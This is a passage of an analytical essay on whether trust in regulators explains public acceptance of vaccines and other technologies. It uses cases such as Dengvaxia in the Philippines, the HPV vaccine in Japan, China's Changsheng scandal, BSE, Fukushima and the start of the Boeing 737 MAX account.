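None of this shows that distrust keeps children from being vaccinated. De Figueiredo and colleagues compared confidence in each country with the share of parents who said that at least one of their children had ever received a childhood vaccine. The correlation was 0.28 for both belief in safety and belief in effectiveness, and 0.45 for belief in importance. Belief in safety would account for only about 8 percent of the variation in vaccination between countries. The link might be stronger with a more demanding measure, because most parents in every country have had at least one child vaccinated at least once.

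In France, fewer than one person in ten strongly agreed that vaccines are safe, but well over nine in ten infants received the vaccines against diphtheria, tetanus and polio, which the law required. In 2018 France extended the requirement from three vaccines to 11. Confidence in vaccines rose between 2015 and 2019, so compulsion caused no obvious collapse in opinion.

In *Vaccine Skepticism Has Risen in the U.S.—And in Many Other Countries*, Yeyati Preiss lists Bulgaria, Hungary and Latvia as other countries that use mandates to keep vaccination rates above 90 percent, although they are among the most sceptical in the world. Most Bulgarians have their children vaccinated when the law requires it, but Bulgaria had one of the lowest COVID-19 vaccination rates in Europe when adults could choose. The vaccines and the people receiving them were different, but the law is a likelier explanation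 for the gap than a sudden change in how much Bulgarians trust officials.

A mandate secures use, which is only one of the four kinds of acceptance. People can still dislike the vaccine and vote against whoever imposed it. High coverage may not last either. Yeyati Preiss notes that confidence in Austria fell by 15 points between 2015 and 2023, and that coverage with the combined diphtheria, tetanus and whooping-cough vaccine fell from 93 percent in 2015 to 85 percent in 2024. In Romania, where confidence also fell, coverage dropped from 89 to 79 percent over the same period.

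People's stated attitudes to COVID-19 vaccines were also a poor guide to whether they got vaccinated. *Major study suggests transparent communication is key to vaccine uptake* (Joi, 2026) describes a Lancet study of 1.1 million people, which found that many who had been hesitant later chose to be vaccinated as evidence about the new vaccines accumulated. In the nine-country study of trust in scientists reviewed by Conway-Moore and colleagues, trust predicted intentions to get vaccinated in every group of countries, but it predicted actual vaccination only in Britain, the United States, Australia and New Zealand.

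Trust may matter more when people are under less pressure to get vaccinated. *Influence of COVID-19 on trust in routine immunization* (Lazarus, White and colleagues, 2024) reports a later survey of 1,000 adults in each of 23 countries, conducted in October 2023. About 61 percent of people in the middle-income countries trusted their government in general, compared with 52 percent in the rich ones, though chance could explain that difference. In the middle-income countries, 87 percent had received at least one COVID-19 dose, compared with 88 percent in the rich ones. But among vaccinated people, booster acceptance was 79 percent in the middle-income countries and 63 percent in the rich ones. Governments and employers had pressed people hard to take the first dose but much less to take later ones. The difference in booster acceptance may therefore reflect trust, although people in rich countries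 may simply have felt less need for another injection.

### The danger of going without

A vaccine carries nearly the same risk in every country, but the risk from the disease varies. A parent in a district with regular measles outbreaks has a much stronger reason to value the vaccine than one who has never seen a case. She may also call it "safe" because she is comparing it with the disease. Some of the variation in confidence on the map may therefore be a reasonable response to differences in danger, not a result of differences in trust.

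COVID-19 fits this explanation. Across the 26 European countries, vaccine acceptance correlated at 0.44 with deaths in the first months of the pandemic and at 0.59 with the number of days under strict lockdown before vaccines arrived. In the multilevel model, an index combining the two was associated with a 2.8-point rise in acceptance, a larger rise than the one associated with belief in the vaccine itself. Bergmann and colleagues interpret lockdowns as a sign of danger that made people less complacent, but people may also have wanted the vaccine so that the restrictions would end.

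D'Silva and colleagues found a similar pattern between countries. Brazilians were the most worried about illness from COVID-19, at 83 percent, and also trusted the vaccines most.

But disease can't explain the most striking contrast on the map, between Argentina and France. By 2015 measles no longer circulated continuously in Argentina, whereas France had an epidemic of more than 20,000 cases between 2008 and 2011. If more disease made people more enthusiastic about vaccines, the French should have been more enthusiastic than the Argentines.

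### Whose trust predicts best

Trust in health institutions generally predicts vaccination better than trust in politicians does. Bergmann and colleagues found a stronger correlation for health institutions (0.47) than for politicians (0.23), though with so few countries the difference could be chance. D'Silva and colleagues cite a 17-country survey in which trust in health institutions was linked to vaccine confidence and trust in political leaders was not. Earlier results on trust in government conflict. Surveys of 19 and eight countries found a link, but a study of 25 samples found none.

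Trust in health workers may matter even more. In 43 countries, de Figueiredo and colleagues found that parents who trusted health workers above family, friends or other non-medical sources for medical advice were more likely to have had a child vaccinated. They did not list trust in the government's medical advice, which the same survey measured, among the most consistent predictors. Lazarus and colleagues found that people rated their own doctor or nurse highest as a source of information, at 6.9 out of 10, although a high average score doesn't show that this trust changes anyone's decision.

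Researchers have mostly studied trust in government, which predicts vaccination less well than trust in health systems does. Of 154 reports on trust and health behaviour in *Trust, trust repair, and public health*, 110 concerned trust in government and 31 trust in health systems. Some reviews don't separate trust in different institutions. *From Vaccine Skepticism to Institutional Distrust* argues that institutional trust plays a central role in vaccination, but it groups together trust in science, governments, health authorities and regulators, so a strong result for scientists appears to support a claim about regulators.

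Government may still play a part, however. Karafillakis reports that vaccine confidence in the EU fell fastest among young adults between 2018 and 2022, and that trust in government was the strongest correlate of the decline in that group. The sharp falls in the Philippines, Japan and the United States also involved decisions by public authorities.

Confidence in vaccines varies far more across countries than the risk of the vaccines does, but the claim that trust in the regulator explains this variation has much less support. If the association were entirely causal, trust in health authorities could account for about a fifth of the differences in COVID-19 vaccination between European countries, and possibly more without Bulgaria and Romania. But health authorities run campaigns and advise patients as well as overseeing products. The same regulator, the European Medicines Agency, assessed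 the vaccines for all 26 countries, and Bergmann and colleagues had no measure of trust in it.

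## When trust in vaccine authorities collapsed

If people accept vaccines because they trust the authorities, acceptance should fall when that trust collapses, even if the vaccines are as safe as before. In Pakistan, the damage to trust began with a foreign spy agency. The Philippines, Japan, Denmark, Ireland, China and the United States are a closer test of trust in the people responsible for vaccines, because the damage there began with a vaccine, its manufacturer or the government.

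### A dengue vaccine with a real danger

Dengue is a mosquito-borne disease caused by four related viruses. A first infection is usually mild, but a second infection with a different virus is more likely to be severe. In April 2016 the Philippine health department began giving Dengvaxia, the first licensed dengue vaccine, to schoolchildren aged nine and over in the worst-affected regions. The doses alone cost more than the whole national vaccination programme had cost in 2015, according to Scientific American's *How the World’s First Dengue Vaccination Drive Ended in Disaster*.

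Some doctors had objected. In the manufacturer's trials, vaccinated Asian children aged two to five were seven times as likely as unvaccinated ones to be hospitalized with dengue in the third year. In March 2016 the epidemiologists Antonio and Leonila Dans and other medical professionals warned the health secretary, Janette Garin, that the vaccine might also harm some older children. The World Health Organization's advisers thought the hospital figures could be due to chance and supported vaccination from age nine where dengue was common. Garin later said doctors who spread "misinformation" about Dengvaxia would be responsible for every death it could have prevented.

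The critics were largely right about the danger. In November 2017 the manufacturer, Sanofi Pasteur, announced that Dengvaxia could make a later case of dengue worse in people who had not had the disease before vaccination. The vaccine partly mimics a first infection, so a child's first real infection can behave like a second. By then more than 830,000 Filipino children had received at least one dose.

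In *Estimating the proportion of vaccine-induced hospitalized dengue cases among Dengvaxia vaccinees*, Flasche, Wilder-Smith and colleagues (2019) calculated how much harm to expect over five years. They assumed that 85 percent of the children had already had dengue, and applied the relative risks from the trials. The table shows the calculation for 100 children. One unit is the risk that an unvaccinated child who has never had dengue will need hospital treatment for it.

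| | 85 children who have had dengue | 15 children who have not | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the vaccine | 85 × 1.72 = 146 | 15 × 1.00 = 15 | 161 |
| With the vaccine | 146 × 0.20 = 29 | 15 × 1.44 = 22 | 51 |
| Change | −117 | +7 | −110 |

Before rounding, the increase in the third column is 6.6 units. The vaccine would therefore prevent about 117 ÷ 6.6 ≈ 18 hospital admissions for each one it caused, and it would cause about 13 percent of the admissions among vaccinated children (6.6 ÷ 51). For severe dengue, it would prevent only ten cases for each one it caused, and it would cause 28 percent of the remaining cases.

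These estimates depend on how many children had already had dengue. If only 70 percent had, the vaccine would account for 20 percent of admissions, not 13. The share could also be lower, because the trial results for previously uninfected children aged nine to 16 are imprecise enough to be consistent with no extra risk.

Scientific American reports that by September 2018, 154 of the vaccinated children had died of various illnesses, 19 of them from dengue. Flasche and colleagues speculate that the 28 percent might apply to deaths too. The vaccine would then be responsible for about five of the 19 dengue deaths, and probably fewer, because the extra risk in the trials appeared only about two years after vaccination.

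So the programme was likely to prevent far more hospital admissions among children than it caused. But about 125,000 children may have faced a higher risk because of it, and most parents had no way of knowing whether their own child was one of them. Parents had good reason to be angry about Dengvaxia, but no comparable reason to doubt the measles vaccine.

### Distrust of other vaccines

Many Filipinos came to doubt vaccines in general. *Vaccine confidence plummets in the Philippines following dengue vaccine scare* (Larson, Hartigan-Go and de Figueiredo, 2018) compares surveys from 2015 and 2018, before and after the announcement. The share of people who strongly agreed that vaccines are safe fell from 82 to 21 percent. Strong agreement that they are effective fell from 82 to 22 percent, and that they are important from 93 to 32 percent.

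Counting only the strongest answers overstates how many people turned against vaccines, but a 61-point drop is still enormous, and it happened even though the risk of almost every vaccine in use had stayed the same.

A small study in Quezon City asked about the health department, which the survey had not done. Valido, Laksanawati and Utarini interviewed 12 parents in November 2017 and held group discussions with 41 parents of vaccinated children the following January (*Acceptability of the dengue vaccination among parents in urban poor communities*, 2018). In the interviews, parents who knew little about Dengvaxia said they had relied on the department and its health workers. One reasoned that the government would not run a programme without good intentions.

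By January, parents were talking about corruption and the large sums of money involved. "Now I doubt the health department's programs," one said. Some were refusing other school vaccinations. They had lost faith in the department's motives as much as in its competence, the two parts of trust in a regulator. But they also feared that their children would die, so even in this case parents distrusted the department and feared a vaccine at the same time.

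In February 2018 a Philippine health undersecretary said that only 60 percent of children were getting their scheduled vaccines, against a target of around 85 percent (Santos, 2018, *Dengue vaccine panic in Philippines*). The government declared a measles outbreak in February 2019 and a polio outbreak that September, 19 years after the country had become polio-free. Ong Lim (2021) reports 70,000 measles cases and 841 deaths.

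Dengvaxia was only part of the cause of the measles and polio outbreaks. *Progress Toward Measles Elimination* shows that measles vaccination in the Philippines had been too low since 1998, and that the disease had surged in 2013 and 2014. Many of the people who could catch measles in 2019 had missed their vaccinations long before anyone worried about the dengue vaccine. *Philippine disease outbreaks linked to vaccine fear* likewise attributes the polio outbreak only partly to reluctant parents.

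Wachinger, Reñosa and colleagues (2025) report in *Medical knowledge, political tension, and social relevance* that confidence seemed to be recovering by 2020. Vaccination rates have remained well below the national target of 95 percent, according to *Behavioural and social drivers of routine childhood immunization*, though the pandemic disrupted them again.

### The same warning in Brazil

Other countries that had licensed Dengvaxia changed their guidelines and labels without a comparable uproar, according to LSHTM's *Dramatic drop in public confidence after Philippines dengue vaccine controversy*. Most of them had little cause for uproar because they had no mass vaccination programme. Of the 11 countries that had approved the vaccine for sale, only the Philippines and Brazil had one, and Brazil's covered just 30 towns and cities in the state of Paraná (*Philippines stops risky dengue shots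 from Sanofi* (2017)). Paraná, where about 300,000 people had received the vaccine, is therefore the only fair comparison with the Philippines.

Brazil's medicines regulator, Anvisa (2017), advised against vaccinating people who had never had dengue and promised to publish updates. Paraná's government continued its vaccination programme. Its health secretary pointed out that the state had recorded 56,351 dengue cases in the year before vaccination began, but only 1,061 since.

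That was a poor argument, because dengue comes in cycles and there had been an epidemic the year before. *Dengue Incidence Following Mass Vaccination* (da Costa-Ribeiro, Krainski and colleagues, 2025) later estimated that the campaign reduced cases by about 8 percent. Paraná avoided a panic, but not because its officials explained the evidence better than Philippine officials did.

Many people in Paraná also started the dengue vaccine course without finishing it. *Vaccination coverage and adherence to a dengue vaccination program* (Preto, Maron de Mello and colleagues, 2021), a study funded by Sanofi Pasteur, found that 60.5 percent of the target group had one dose but only 28.6 percent had all three. Of those who began in the first phase of the campaign, 50.8 percent completed the course on schedule, compared with 18.8 percent of those who began in the second.

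Since the course took about a year, most people in the first phase would have been due their last dose before the warning, and most in the second phase after it. *The role of antibody-dependent enhancement in dengue vaccination* suggests that the new restrictions could explain the falling numbers. Some of those who dropped out may have been following Anvisa's advice, which would be a sign of trust. Distrust doesn't seem to have spread to other vaccines for long, if at all. In the seven-country survey of 2023, Brazilians trusted COVID-19 vaccines the most.

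The main difference was political. A new president had taken office in the Philippines in June 2016, shortly after his predecessor's government launched the vaccination programme. Larson told VOA that the announcement was an opportunity to "jump on the previous government". The president's office called the programme a sham, and the Public Attorney's office investigated one child's death with a televised autopsy.

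For *Misinformation, infighting, backlash, and an 'endless' recovery* (2022), Reñosa, Wachinger and colleagues interviewed 19 people who worked on vaccination policy in the Philippines. Some said that health department doctors who could have explained the risk often had to keep quiet because of legal investigations. Education department officials, whose schools had hosted the vaccinations, complained that their colleagues in health had let them take the blame, and parents following the dispute would have heard one part of the government accuse another of killing children.

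The age of those vaccinated may have mattered too. In 28 of Paraná's 30 municipalities, the vaccine went to people aged 15 to 27, many of whom could decide for themselves. In the Philippines, parents had agreed to it for nine-year-olds, and Valido and colleagues found that these parents felt guilty as well as frightened.

### A recommendation withdrawn in Japan

The vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), the main cause of cervical cancer, caused alarm in several countries without any comparable evidence of harm. Japan made it free for girls aged 12 to 16 in April 2013. *The last strategy for re-dissemination of HPV vaccination in Japan* describes how the press had just turned against the vaccine, with repeated reports of girls who had fallen ill after the injection. The health ministry stopped recommending it that June.

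World Health Organization reviews in 2014, 2016 and 2017 found no evidence that the HPV vaccine had caused the reported illnesses, according to *Determinants of Parental Intention to Vaccinate Young Adolescent Girls*. Japan's health ministry still withheld its recommendation, although any girl who asked could get the vaccine for free. The Washington think tank CSIS (2014) called this "a confusing state of limbo". The vaccination rate dropped from 70 percent to almost zero and stayed there for eight years (*Cervical Cancer Protection in Japan*).

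Japanese mothers could have produced the same collapse by trusting the ministry, even though it looks like a loss of trust. *How populist-aligned views affect receipt of non-COVID-19-related public health interventions* reports that, among the 1,407 mothers surveyed in Fukuoka, those who trusted the government's handling of vaccination had 2.40 times the odds of having a vaccinated daughter after adjustment for other differences, and 4.49 times the odds before it. If half of the distrustful mothers had vaccinated their daughters, those ratios would imply that 71 percent of the trusting mothers had done so with the adjustment, and 82 percent without it.

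The mothers filled in their questionnaires between November 2012 and April 2013, when the government was still encouraging vaccination, so those who trusted it had a reason to agree. Two months later the ministry changed its advice, which gave mothers who trusted it a reason to wait. A fall in vaccination is therefore not by itself evidence of a fall in trust, though the study can't show how mothers actually responded.

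Trust in the government was not the strongest influence even before the suspension. *Factors Influencing Maternal Acceptance of Human Papillomavirus Vaccination for Their School-Aged Daughters* (2015) reported adjusted odds ratios of 9.26 for thinking it important that the vaccine was free and 4.65 for a sense of parental duty. The vaccine remained free after June 2013, but without a recommendation, mothers could no longer be sure whether parental duty meant having their daughters vaccinated.

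Once mothers had become wary, restoring the recommendation would not have persuaded many of them by itself. In an internet survey of 2,060 mothers whose daughters were still unvaccinated in May 2015, only 4.1 percent said that a restored recommendation, with no other conditions, would make them more likely to encourage vaccination. The ministry resumed its recommendation in 2022.

### Denmark and Ireland

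Danish and Irish parents heard similar stories about girls with chronic pain, dizziness and exhaustion, but their health authorities kept recommending the vaccine. In 2015 the European Medicines Agency reviewed the two syndromes that had raised the most concern and found no evidence that the vaccine caused them.

Vaccination fell sharply in both countries anyway. In Denmark, more than 90 percent of girls born in 2000 got the vaccine, but at first fewer than 40 percent of those born in 2003 did. In Ireland, the share of girls vaccinated fell from 87 percent in the 2014–15 school year to about 51 percent two years later.

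So vaccination rates can collapse without an official reversal, and perhaps without a general loss of trust in the regulator, because a mother can think well of the medicines agency and still be frightened by a television documentary about sick girls. But neither Denmark nor Ireland came close to Japan's near-zero rate, and vaccination in both countries began to recover in 2017, when health authorities, doctors and cancer charities campaigned together. By 2019 the Irish rate had returned to about 70 percent. Danish and Irish parents who changed their minds could return to a consistent official recommendation, which Japanese parents lacked for almost nine years.

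### A manufacturer that broke the rules

In China, a manufacturer was at fault. In November 2017, the national testing institute found that a diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine made by Changsheng was below standard. Changsheng had produced 252,600 doses of it, and children had already received some of them. A second manufacturer had produced another 400,250 substandard doses. In July 2018, news spread that Changsheng had also falsified records and changed its production process without permission while making rabies vaccine.

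A government panel concluded that the defective vaccines gave no protection but had no side effects. The danger was that people didn't know they were unprotected against rabies, which is nearly always fatal once symptoms appear. There were rumours of deaths from dog bites, but no recorded deaths or injuries from the faulty vaccines.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Vaccine confidence in China after the Changsheng vaccine incident*, surveyed 1,115 adults that September and found that only 29.8 percent were confident in vaccines in China. They counted people who chose the middle answer as not confident. The survey had no earlier round, so it doesn't show how far confidence had fallen. The sample was also unusual, because local doctors sent the link to their WeChat groups and 59 percent of respondents had a university degree.

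The survey also classified 54.5 percent of people as dissatisfied with the government's response. Liu and colleagues divided people at the median score, which puts roughly half of them in each group whatever they think, so the figure is weak evidence of how common dissatisfaction was.

Among the more satisfied, 38 percent were confident in vaccines, compared with 23 percent of the less satisfied. After adjustment for other differences, including worries about safety, the more satisfied group had 1.62 times the odds of being confident. This is some evidence that people judge vaccines partly by how the authorities behave, although people who already liked vaccines may have been more forgiving of the authorities.

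Most of the anger was about punishment. The less satisfied group rated the penalties for the company, its managers and local officials at about two out of five, but rated the attention paid by national leaders at three. The government later fined the company about 9 billion yuan and passed a stricter vaccine law. Reported coverage of the compulsory childhood vaccines stayed above 95 percent throughout, but Chinese parents who lost confidence in these vaccines could not easily refuse them.

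### The United States: whose advice to follow

The American case differs from the others because the government itself turned against established vaccine advice. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, became health secretary in February 2025. That June he dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on vaccines, and in January 2026 the CDC reduced the number of vaccines it recommended for every child. No newly discovered danger explained changes on this scale.

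Trust had been falling for years by then. Gallup found that 64 percent of Americans thought the CDC was doing an excellent or good job in 2019, but only 40 percent did in 2021. In polls by KFF, a health policy research organisation, trust in the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses vaccines, fell from 65 to 53 percent between June 2023 and January 2025. Trust in the CDC as a source of information about vaccines fell from 63 percent in September 2023 to 50 percent two years later and 47 percent in January 2026.

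After the change of leadership at the CDC, Republicans at first trusted the agency more, while Democrats, who had trusted it far more than Republicans did, lost much of their confidence in it. The CDC's advice had also become more sceptical of vaccines, and a Democrat who stopped trusting the agency because of that change had no reason to become sceptical herself. Rising trust among Republicans and falling trust among Democrats therefore need not have moved their acceptance of vaccines in the same directions.

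Republican support for vaccines had fallen earlier, when the CDC still firmly supported them. According to Gallup, the share of Republicans who thought it extremely important for parents to vaccinate their children fell from 52 percent in 2019 to 26 percent in 2024, while Democratic opinion hardly changed. That fits the claim better, since Republicans had also lost trust in the agency. But they had spent those years arguing about COVID-19 mandates, which could have lowered both their trust in the CDC and their support for vaccines.

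It is too early to tell from vaccination data how the change of leadership affected uptake. Measles, mumps and rubella vaccination among children starting kindergarten fell from 95.2 percent in the 2019–20 school year to 92.5 percent in 2024–25, but nearly all the children in the later group had reached the age for their injections before Kennedy took office. Even children who started school in 2026 were due their first measles dose several years earlier. Vaccination rates among babies born since 2025 will be a better test.

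Parents who stop trusting the CDC can keep vaccinating on someone else's advice. The American Academy of Pediatrics publishes its own vaccination schedule, and several states have begun issuing joint advice. More than eight in ten Americans told KFF they trusted their own doctor. Older research suggests this trust matters at least as much as trust in government. *How populist-aligned views affect receipt of non-COVID-19-related public health interventions* reviews a 2017 survey of 1,006 Americans in which favourable attitudes to vaccines were more closely linked to trust in people's own health care provider (0.27) than to trust in government medical experts (0.19).

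Many Democrats have therefore probably continued to accept vaccines but turned to other authorities for advice. Switching is harder for families who have no regular doctor or who live in a state whose officials agree with Kennedy.

### Trust, risk and official conflict

The table compares the cases. Its trust and confidence figures come from different questions, so they show the direction of change better than its relative size.

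| Case | Trigger | Actual risk | What the authorities did | Trust or confidence | Uptake | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philippines, 2017 | New findings on Dengvaxia | Real for children who had never had dengue; other vaccines unchanged | Halted the programme, blamed the previous government, banned the vaccine | Strongly agree vaccines are safe: 82% to 21% | Scheduled vaccines: 60%, target about 85% | Confidence rising by 2020; coverage still low |
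| Japan, 2013 | Reports of illness after HPV vaccination | No causal link found | Stopped recommending the vaccine but kept it free | No comparable before-and-after figure | 70% to almost zero | Recommendation restored in 2022 |
| Denmark, 2013–2015 | Similar reports | No causal link found | Kept recommending it | No comparable before-and-after figure | Over 90% to under 40% | Began in 2017 |
| Ireland, 2015 | Similar reports | No causal link found | Kept recommending it | No comparable before-and-after figure | 87% to 51% | About 70% by 2019 |
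| China, 2018 | Changsheng's substandard vaccines and false records | Some people left unprotected; no recorded injuries | Punished the company, tightened the law | 29.8% confident afterwards; no baseline | Reported childhood coverage stayed high | No comparable later figure |
| United States, 2025–2026 | New leadership hostile to established advice | Unchanged | Replaced advisers, recommended fewer vaccines | Trust in CDC on vaccines: 63% (2023) to 47% (2026) | Measles vaccine at kindergarten: 95.2% to 92.5%, mostly before 2025 | Trust still low in January 2026 |

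The claim's fourth premise is that acceptance falls when a regulator loses the public's trust, even though the risk has not changed. The part about risk is well supported. In the Philippines, one vaccine posed a real danger to perhaps 15 percent of the people who received it, but confidence in all vaccines collapsed. In Japan, Denmark and Ireland, vaccination rates fell by 36 percentage points or more with no demonstrated change in risk.

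The role of trust is harder to establish. The only evidence that people refused other vaccines because they had lost trust in the responsible authority comes from a few dozen parents in one Philippine city. The Philippine government was also telling those parents that the vaccine had killed children. In Japan, the ministry's own decision could have emptied the clinics even without any loss of trust. In the United States, trust in the CDC fell by 16 points in a little over two years, but it isn't yet clear that many parents stopped vaccinating as a result.

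To predict acceptance from trust, we need to know what the trusted authority recommends and whether people have another authority to turn to. A fairer test of the premise would be a regulator that lost the public's trust for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a bribery scandal over office buildings, while its advice stayed the same and no politicians got involved. None of these countries provides such a case, because in each of them people also faced frightening claims about a vaccine, a change in official advice, or a public fight over who was to blame.

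## Regulators that failed, and how trust was rebuilt

Distrust of a regulator is sometimes correct. The doctors who doubted the Philippine health department's assurances about Dengvaxia were largely right, and persuading them to trust the department would not have made any child safer. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (2002), the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued against answering a crisis of trust with "a blind rush to place more trust". In a later talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she gave the example of the people who trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff too much and handed him their savings. She would rather people trusted only the trustworthy.

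Trust and trustworthiness can combine in four ways, and each has occurred.

| | The regulator deserves trust | The regulator does not deserve trust |
|---|---|---|
| **People trust it** | Britain's Food Standards Agency in 2025 | The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) while it certified the Boeing 737 MAX |
| **People distrust it** | The US Food and Drug Administration in autumn 2020 | Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency after March 2011 |

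The Food and Drug Administration is the least obvious case in this section. In September 2020, 62 percent of Americans told KFF they were worried that political pressure would make the agency rush a COVID-19 vaccine. On that question, the agency did better than they feared. The next month, despite objections from the White House, it told manufacturers to follow at least half of their trial volunteers for two months after the last dose before applying for authorisation.

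These judgements concern one task in one period, and the FAA had also overseen decades of falling accident rates. A campaign to raise trust would have helped Americans in 2020, but one that made airlines and foreign governments even less inclined to question the 737 MAX would have done harm. Opinion polls can measure trust in a regulator, but it often takes an inquiry, after people have died, to establish whether that trust was deserved.

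O'Neill thought people place trust well when they can check specific claims and question whoever made them. Publishing more documents does not achieve this, because large amounts of unsorted information can leave people more confused. Britain's food hygiene ratings come closer to what she wanted, since a diner who sees a two out of five on the door has a good reason not to trust the business and can eat elsewhere. In the Food Standards Agency's *Food and You 2* (2026), 55 percent of respondents had checked a business's rating in the past year.

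But a café's rating doesn't show whether the agency would be honest about a new cattle disease. Most people couldn't check that themselves, so they need someone competent to do it for them. In her lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, published by Gresham College, O'Neill argued that a good audit can reveal whether an institution is trustworthy and so give people reasons to trust it or not. People then have to trust the auditor, and she accepted that the question of who guards the guardians has no complete answer.

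### British beef

British vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, in 1986. The disease destroys the brains of cattle, and they caught it from feed containing the remains of other cattle. The agriculture ministry was responsible for both the farming industry and much of food safety. In 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras. On 20 March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably spread to people, in whom it causes a fatal brain disease called variant CJD.

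The public inquiry under Lord Phillips reported in October 2000. It found that the government had not lied, according to the conclusions the minister read to Parliament (Hansard, *BSE Inquiry report*, 2000). The government had believed the risk to people was remote, and was so anxious to prevent an alarmist overreaction that it ran a campaign of reassurance. The inquiry called the campaign a mistake and found that the public felt betrayed when the truth came out. The BSE Inquiry (2000) put the number of people dead or thought to be dying at over 80, most of them young. The British total later reached 178.

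The Independent reported that advisory committees had repeatedly watered down their assessments for fear of alarming people. Many officials could see that the disease might cross to humans, but "in their heart of hearts" they felt it never would.

Ministers and officials mostly believed what they told the public about beef, but people still felt betrayed. This is awkward for O'Neill, who called deception the real enemy of trust and thought honest mistakes much less damaging. Perhaps people also feel deceived when someone sounds more certain than the evidence justifies. The safety of beef depended on slaughterhouses removing the brain and spinal cord, and in 1995 inspectors found pieces of spinal cord still attached to carcasses.

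Household purchases of beef fell by about a sixth between 1995 and 1996, according to the National Food Survey. They had recovered about half of that loss by 1997, and by 2000 they were slightly above their 1995 level. Shoppers could easily have kept buying chicken, so the recovery is better evidence that they changed their minds than it would be for a product without substitutes.

People's return to beef after the BSE crisis is poor evidence that a better regulator restored trust, because the Food Standards Agency opened only in April 2000. The risk had also fallen, since from 1996 the government kept cattle over 30 months old, the ones most likely to be infectious, out of the food supply. People may have returned to beef because it was safer or cheaper, or because the epidemic of human deaths that many had feared did not happen.

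The new agency took over food safety from the agriculture ministry, which the government abolished a year later. Just Food wrote at the time that the agency was giving the independent, straightforward advice that had been missing during the crisis. The government also set up a compensation fund for victims (Los Angeles Times, *Britain Minimized ‘Mad Cow’ Illness, Report Says*). But a member of Parliament said in a debate that farmers and victims' families felt bitterly betrayed because nobody who had been in office had apologised or explained (Hansard, 2001).

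Most people who know something about the Food Standards Agency now trust it, but estimates of the share differ. In *Food and You 2*, which surveyed 5,898 adults in the summer of 2025, 79 percent of those with some knowledge of the agency trusted it to do its job. The figure was 60 percent in the March 2026 edition of the agency's *Consumer Insights Tracker*, a monthly survey of about 2,000 members of an online panel. Members of the panel volunteer for surveys and may follow current issues more closely than other people. Neither survey goes back to the 1990s, so neither can measure how much trust the change of regulator won back.

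Trust in the agency doesn't make people welcome every food it might approve. In the same tracker in October 2025, 44 percent thought cell-grown meat should not go on sale, 34 percent thought it should, and 56 percent said they wouldn't eat it. Memories of BSE also made people doubt official assurances about GM food, according to focus groups described in the ESRC Global Environmental Change Programme's *The politics of GM food* (1999).

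### Fukushima

Japan's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the electricity at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down.

A commission appointed by Japan's parliament concluded in July 2012 that the disaster was man-made. It found that the agency and the plant's owner, Tepco, had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could knock out all the power. The agency also knew that Tepco had not prepared for this, but never gave specific orders to fix the problem. The commission blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the company.

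This case also involved deception of the kind O'Neill had in mind. In July 2011 another power company, Chubu Electric, disclosed that the agency had asked it to plant favourable questions at a 2007 public meeting about nuclear power. Anyone reassured by that meeting had trusted a regulator that was trying to mislead them.

In the Edelman Trust Barometer, trust in the Japanese government fell from 51 to 25 percent within a year. The survey covered only well-educated, well-off people and did not ask about the nuclear regulator. Japan's use of nuclear power fell further than trust did, and none of the 54 reactors it had before the Fukushima accident produced any electricity in 2014.

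In September 2012 the government replaced the agency with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, an independent commission outside the industry ministry. The Authority introduced stricter standards for earthquakes and tsunamis in 2013 and made every reactor pass a new review. In November 2024 it refused for the first time to let a reactor restart, because there might be an active fault beneath it. By the end of that year 14 reactors had restarted, but nuclear power still supplied less than a tenth of Japan's electricity, compared with more than a quarter before the accident.

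Public opinion took about as long to change. In Asahi Shimbun polls, only about 30 percent of people favoured restarting reactors for most of the following decade. In February 2023, 51 percent were in favour and 42 percent against, the first majority in favour since the accident. The new regulator was ten years old by then, but fuel prices had jumped only the year before, after Russia invaded Ukraine. The timing suggests that people changed their minds because they saw more need for the reactors, not because they had come to trust the Authority.

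### Whether disasters always destroy trust

Bearth and Siegrist (2022), in *The Social Amplification of Risk Framework*, looked at how Europeans reacted to Fukushima and questioned whether a disaster destroys public trust in everyone responsible for a technology, as many officials assume. They argued that surveys give hardly any evidence of a general collapse in trust, though researchers too often treat it as a dwindling resource. In a 2017 Eurobarometer report, for example, trust in the national government had risen or held steady in most countries.

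That evidence concerns trust in governments, so it can't show whether trust in nuclear regulators fell. A more direct study, which Bearth and Siegrist also cite, suggests that it did. Visschers and Siegrist questioned 790 people in Switzerland five months before the accident and again just after it. Trust in those responsible for nuclear power was lower the second time, although Swiss regulators had done nothing new. But people who had been more trusting than others before the accident generally still were afterwards.

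Acceptance of nuclear power also fell, and Bearth and Siegrist report that this was more closely linked to a drop in perceived benefits than to a rise in perceived risk. In Germany, an ethics committee appointed after the accident recommended abandoning nuclear power and described a fast, clean and affordable switch to other sources. If such a switch was possible, there seemed little point in keeping the reactors, however well the regulator supervised them. Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023.

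News coverage may have contributed. American newspapers presented Fukushima as an isolated natural disaster, while German ones discussed energy policy and alternatives to nuclear power. French and British coverage focused on the tsunami, and German and Swiss coverage on what the accident meant for their own plants. But journalists may have been responding to opinions their readers already held, so Bearth and Siegrist don't claim to know how much the coverage changed people's minds.

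They also suggest that the fear of losing trust can change policy before trust has changed much. Chancellor Angela Merkel, previously a strong advocate of nuclear power, announced shortly before elections that she would no longer accept its remaining risk. Bearth and Siegrist think German politicians were partly afraid that the public's distrust of the industry would spread to them. This is an interpretation rather than a measurement, but it would explain why Germany abandoned its reactors even though its own regulator had not failed.

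### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor set off an automatic system called MCAS, which kept pushing the nose down while the pilots fought to raise it. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing had left the system out of the pilots' manual.

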